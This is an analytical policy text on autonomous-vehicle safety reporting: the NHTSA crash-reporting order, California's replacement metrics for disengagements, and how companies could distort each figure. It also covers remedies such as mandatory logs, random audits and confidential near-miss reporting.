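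## Whether newer reporting rules are harder to distort

A crash usually leaves damage and often a witness, so it is harder for a company to deny one than to argue that a takeover was routine. The main federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, requires companies to report crashes. California counted disengagements until April 2026, when it replaced them with several narrower measures. A simple way to test either set of rules is to ask how a company could improve its numbers without making its vehicles safer.

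### Which crashes companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to 106 named companies that make vehicles or driving systems or operate automated fleets. Owners and drivers do not have to report anything. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company's vehicle can count as involved without touching anything, for example if someone alleges that its sudden braking made two other cars collide.

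The table shows the current deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 3 and above | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to a hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, none of the above | Middle of the next month | No report |
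| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Middle of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. It also counts if someone tried to switch the system on during that time but it did not turn on. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30 seconds allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the car is driving itself.

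A system that switches off early to keep a crash out of the count would have to do so more than 30 seconds before impact. At 108 km/h, the car would then be more than 900 meters from the obstacle, and almost any awake driver would have time to take over. Gaming the rule this way would produce a good handover. The drawback is that the rule also counts some crashes the system did not cause, such as one in which the driver switches the system off, drives for 25 seconds and runs a red light.

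### What the order stopped capturing in June 2025

NHTSA narrowed the order on June 16, 2025. Some of the changes lost little information. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes, so they had to keep staff available on weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says that duplicate reports of the same crash from several companies had little value and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the new reports, down from 31,319.

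Other changes removed whole groups of crashes from the reporting requirement. A crash in which a Level 2 car leaves the road and needs towing no longer has to be reported if no airbag deployed, nobody went to a hospital and the car struck no pedestrian or cyclist. For Level 3 and above, the order used to cover every crash, but it now omits minor ones in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

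Together, these minor crashes are one of the few signs of needless braking. NHTSA considers them unlikely to lead to an investigation, which is probably right for any single crash. But if a robotaxi stops for a shadow and the car behind bumps into it, causing $800 of damage, nobody has to report this to NHTSA, even if it happens every week. The agency acknowledges that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, but relies on more severe crashes, complaints and news stories to reveal the problem. The company also estimates the damage itself, and an estimate of $950 instead of $1,050 removes the crash from the count.

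Companies no longer have to file a report for a month in which they had no crashes. This saves work, but when NHTSA receives nothing, it cannot tell whether the company had no crashes, did not learn of them or failed to report them.

Companies also have a reason to label a system Level 2, because they report fewer kinds of crash for Level 2 systems. The order limits this by treating a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends the finished version to be one. NHTSA notes on its data page that companies have still mistakenly reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the records.

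In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on keeping the order for three more years. Most commenters supported the extension but wanted changes. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, called the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect data on near misses and total mileage and to have someone verify the reports. In May, NHTSA declined all three requests and kept the order as it was.

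NHTSA left mileage out of the order because it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. But without mileage in the reports, a company whose crashes doubled because its fleet doubled looks the same as one whose crashes doubled because its software got worse. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A separate planned rule, listed in the Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule*, would identify measures to predict and track the safety of automated driving.

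### Companies that do not know about their crashes

A company must report a crash only once it has notice of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include news stories, lawsuits and unverified claims, but the order does not require companies to build systems to detect crashes. A company that collects less data can therefore still report fewer crashes.

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 mph, killing three people. According to the NTSB, neither the car nor its driver responded to the stopped vehicle in either crash. Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the second when NTSB investigators called about a month after it happened.

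Ford's cars already sent the company data on how drivers used BlueCruise, but not on airbag deployments. In the Philadelphia crash, the car also made an automatic emergency call, which took about seven minutes to connect. The call gave details of the crash but not whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had designed none of these programs to find reportable crashes. NTSB did not accuse the company of avoiding the information on purpose.

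The national figures suggest Ford is not unusual. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next highest carmaker reported 99, and nine reported fewer than 10 each. Yet more than half of new cars from several other large manufacturers can combine lane centering with adaptive cruise control. The NTSB concluded that companies are probably underreporting Level 2 crashes.

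Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by its cars. Without those crashes, it would have reported about 415, roughly four times as many as the next carmaker instead of 25 times as many. This calculation exaggerates the effect of Tesla's data collection, because the company would have heard about some of those crashes in other ways. The remaining gap could come from how often people use each system, how well it works, or both. We can't tell which from the number of crashes alone, so it is a poor basis for calling Tesla's system more dangerous or Ford's safer.

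Consumer Reports (2026), the consumer testing organization, proposed requiring any company technically able to receive data from its vehicles to identify and report crashes. Companies would then no longer benefit from not looking for crashes, at least if their cars are connected. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers information from any source. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a company can still choose what information to receive.

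NTSB (2026) recommended a stronger remedy, which would require every new car capable of Level 2 driving to notify its manufacturer of a reportable crash. If all companies had the same equipment, a company would no longer look worse because it was better at detecting crashes. The recommendation does not bind NHTSA.

### California's replacements for disengagement reports

The California DMV ended disengagement reports because, in its words, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports mixed failures with precautionary and routine interventions. The industry opposed expanding them and argued that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The department agreed. Its replacement counts takeovers after a system failure, and the department acknowledged that stakeholders had advocated for it.

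The companies that would report the new measure helped choose it, which is a good reason to examine its definition closely. An industry proposal can still be good, and the department's criticism of the old reports was largely correct.

| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a system failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver |
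| Immobilization | The vehicle stops in an active lane and cannot continue without retrieval or manual help | Vehicles operating without a driver |
| Hard braking | Speed drops by at least 3 m/s, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
| Miles traveled | Distance driven, submitted in a standard format | Applications to expand driverless testing, and regular reports |
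| Crashes | Crashes the company has reported to NHTSA | Applications to expand driverless testing, and regular reports |

A company that wants to expand its driverless testing, for example to new areas or higher speeds, must report its system failures, hard braking and crashes from the previous year. The department also receives operational data monthly or quarterly. It expects this data to give it a better view of incidents in testing and in commercial service, which the old reports left out.

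Standard electronic templates with fixed fields and units should also help, because a company that has to fill in separate fields will find it harder to describe thousands of different events as "operator takeover". However, nobody can yet check how informative the new entries are.

### How a company could improve each number

The failure measure gives employers less reason to discourage caution, because a test driver who takes over as a precaution no longer adds to a published total. But the company decides which takeovers were precautionary. If a car drifts toward a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the company could call this a degradation of the system or a careful driver's response to a system that was working normally. If an independent reviewer would attribute 50 of a company's takeovers to failures, the company could cut its total by 40% by labeling 20 of them precautionary.

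An honest company could also read "malfunction or degradation" narrowly, as covering only faults. Among the 2021 disengagements described earlier, far fewer came from faults than from the limits of a working system, such as missing an object. Under the narrow reading, the new reports would leave out most perception and planning errors. The department could reduce this problem by publishing examples, including one where every component works but the software misjudges the scene.

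Immobilizations are easier for outsiders to check, because a stopped car blocks traffic and people take videos of it. However, a car that starts moving again after a remote assistant's advice does not seem to meet the definition, since nobody has driven or retrieved it. A company could leave a car in the lane for 20 minutes while assistants try different suggestions, instead of sending someone to drive it away after five. It would then report fewer immobilizations, even though the street was blocked for longer. Many of the cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut would probably not count for the same reason. Reporting the length of every stop in a live lane, however it ended, would include these cases.

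A company could also lower the number by making its cars less likely to stop. A car that drives on through a confusing junction won't be immobilized there, but it may hit someone. Teaching cars to reach the curb before stopping, however, would both lower the number and improve safety. The measure therefore works best alongside crash reports, which would reveal some of the harm from driving on.

Hard braking has the sharpest reporting threshold. A car that brakes at 4.9 m/s² never triggers a report, however long it brakes. From 35 mph, it needs about 25 meters to stop at that rate, compared with about 15 meters at 8 m/s². If a child steps out 20 meters ahead, a car braking at the higher rate stops in time, but at the lower rate it is still moving at about 16 mph when it reaches the child. These figures ignore the delay before the brakes act, which would make both outcomes worse. No sensible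 engineer would limit emergency braking this way, but the incentive to avoid a report could affect milder cases, where the software has some choice about how firmly to brake.

The safe way to reduce hard braking is to slow down earlier, and a company that did so would deserve its lower number. The department originally wanted companies to describe what caused each braking event and what they had done about it, but dropped this requirement because collecting and reviewing the descriptions by hand would take too much work. As a result, a necessary stop for a child looks the same in the data as an unnecessary stop for a shadow. Asking for causes in a random sample of events would preserve much of the information for a small fraction of the work.

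California's braking measure also misses much of the driving near pedestrians and cyclists, because most San Francisco streets have speed limits below 35 mph. If the robotaxi in the earlier example stops for a shadow on a 25 mph street, the braking rule will not cover the stop, and NHTSA will not receive a report of the minor rear-end crash that follows.

Mileage makes it possible to calculate rates, but easy miles will still make a company's rates look better unless it reports mileage by type of road. California asks companies for the crash reports they have sent to NHTSA, so an application to expand testing has the same gaps as the federal data. These gaps are less serious for robotaxi companies than for carmakers with Level 2 systems, because robotaxi companies usually know about their crashes.

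### What disappears with precautionary takeovers

The most important information California loses under the newer rules is the record of takeovers in which the driver noticed a danger that the software missed. The most informative events in Google's first report were probably the 13 takeovers that, according to its simulator replays, prevented a collision. A company could now leave out similar takeovers by arguing that the system had not failed.

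The new measures can miss events like the one in 2017, when a Cruise test car stopped in a crosswalk. The car had a driver, who moved it, so it would not meet a definition of immobilization limited to driverless vehicles. Cruise held that nothing had failed, so by its account the event would not count as a takeover after a failure. The car did not crash, and there is no sign that it braked hard. The old rule covered takeovers needed for safety, so critics had a basis for objecting when Cruise left the event out.

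The department can still ask a company about any incident on a public road. This power is valuable when a video or complaint alerts the department to an incident, but much less useful for a takeover that only the test driver noticed.

Restoring the old count would bring back its incentives. A better rule would require companies to keep the sensor data from every takeover for a fixed period, without publishing a total, and let reviewers examine a sample. Drivers could then take over whenever they had doubts, and data from the dangerous cases would still be available for study.

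### Penalties and access to logs

Under the federal order, a company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The $1.5 million civil penalty that Cruise agreed to pay is about 1% of that maximum. A fine deters in proportion to the chance of being caught. If hiding a crash saves a company $500,000 and the chance of being caught is 2%, the fine would have to exceed $25 million for reporting the crash to be cheaper on average.

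Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or provide information that is false or misleading. The offense is more serious if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result, and senior managers can be personally liable. Personal liability may deter a manager who would treat a fine as a business expense. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet that these offenses make reports more accurate. They would also do little about a company that honestly follows a narrow definition.

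Direct access to logs would raise the chance of discovery. The Ford investigations show its value and its limits. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise computer recorded that the system was on, had detected no threat and had given the driver no warning to take over. The driver-monitoring camera classified the driver as attentive, although its one saved image showed a dark object in the driver's hand. Investigators could tell from these records that the car had failed to detect the danger, which a report giving only the time and severity of the crash would not have shown.

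But the computer had saved only two seconds of data from before the impact, and in San Antonio it failed to record the crash at all. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and without it neither they nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. NTSB therefore recommended that new Level 2 cars record, at a minimum, when the system is available, when it is on, when an attempt to switch it on fails, what alerts it gives the driver and what faults occur. Such records would let an outsider measure the intervals of a handover without depending on the company's summary.

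### Evidence from random audits

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a randomized experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

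Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true values were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the repeated measurements. Smokestack pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of a takeover. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that independent checks can change what people record and how companies act.

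NHTSA rejected additional verification partly because it would delay the first report of a crash. An audit months later would avoid that delay. The agency expects 9,574 reports and updates a year. Auditing 2% of them at 20 hours each would take about 3,800 hours, about a fifth of the time NHTSA expects companies to spend on reporting. Auditors would also have to look for missing reports, for example by drawing a random sample of police crash records for Level 2 cars and checking whether the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA already compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but it has not published an estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

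### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation has a way to collect reports of events that companies and workers would rather not publicize. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

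The US aviation regulator set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents do not qualify. People have since submitted more than two million reports.

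The volume of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes when they trust the recipient. It does not show how many accidents the program has prevented, because aircraft, training and traffic control also improved over the same period. Voluntary reports also cannot be used to calculate a rate of near misses, since an increase in reports may reflect more danger or more willingness to report.

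That limitation could be an advantage for automated vehicles, because companies have little reason to suppress a total that nobody can use to rank them. Test drivers and remote workers could tell an independent body about a precautionary takeover or a wrong answer, and the body could warn every company if several reports described the same hazard. NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because of the extra burden, but a voluntary program would largely avoid that objection. Employees would need legal protection, because a driver in a small fleet on a known route can be easy to identify even from a report without a name.
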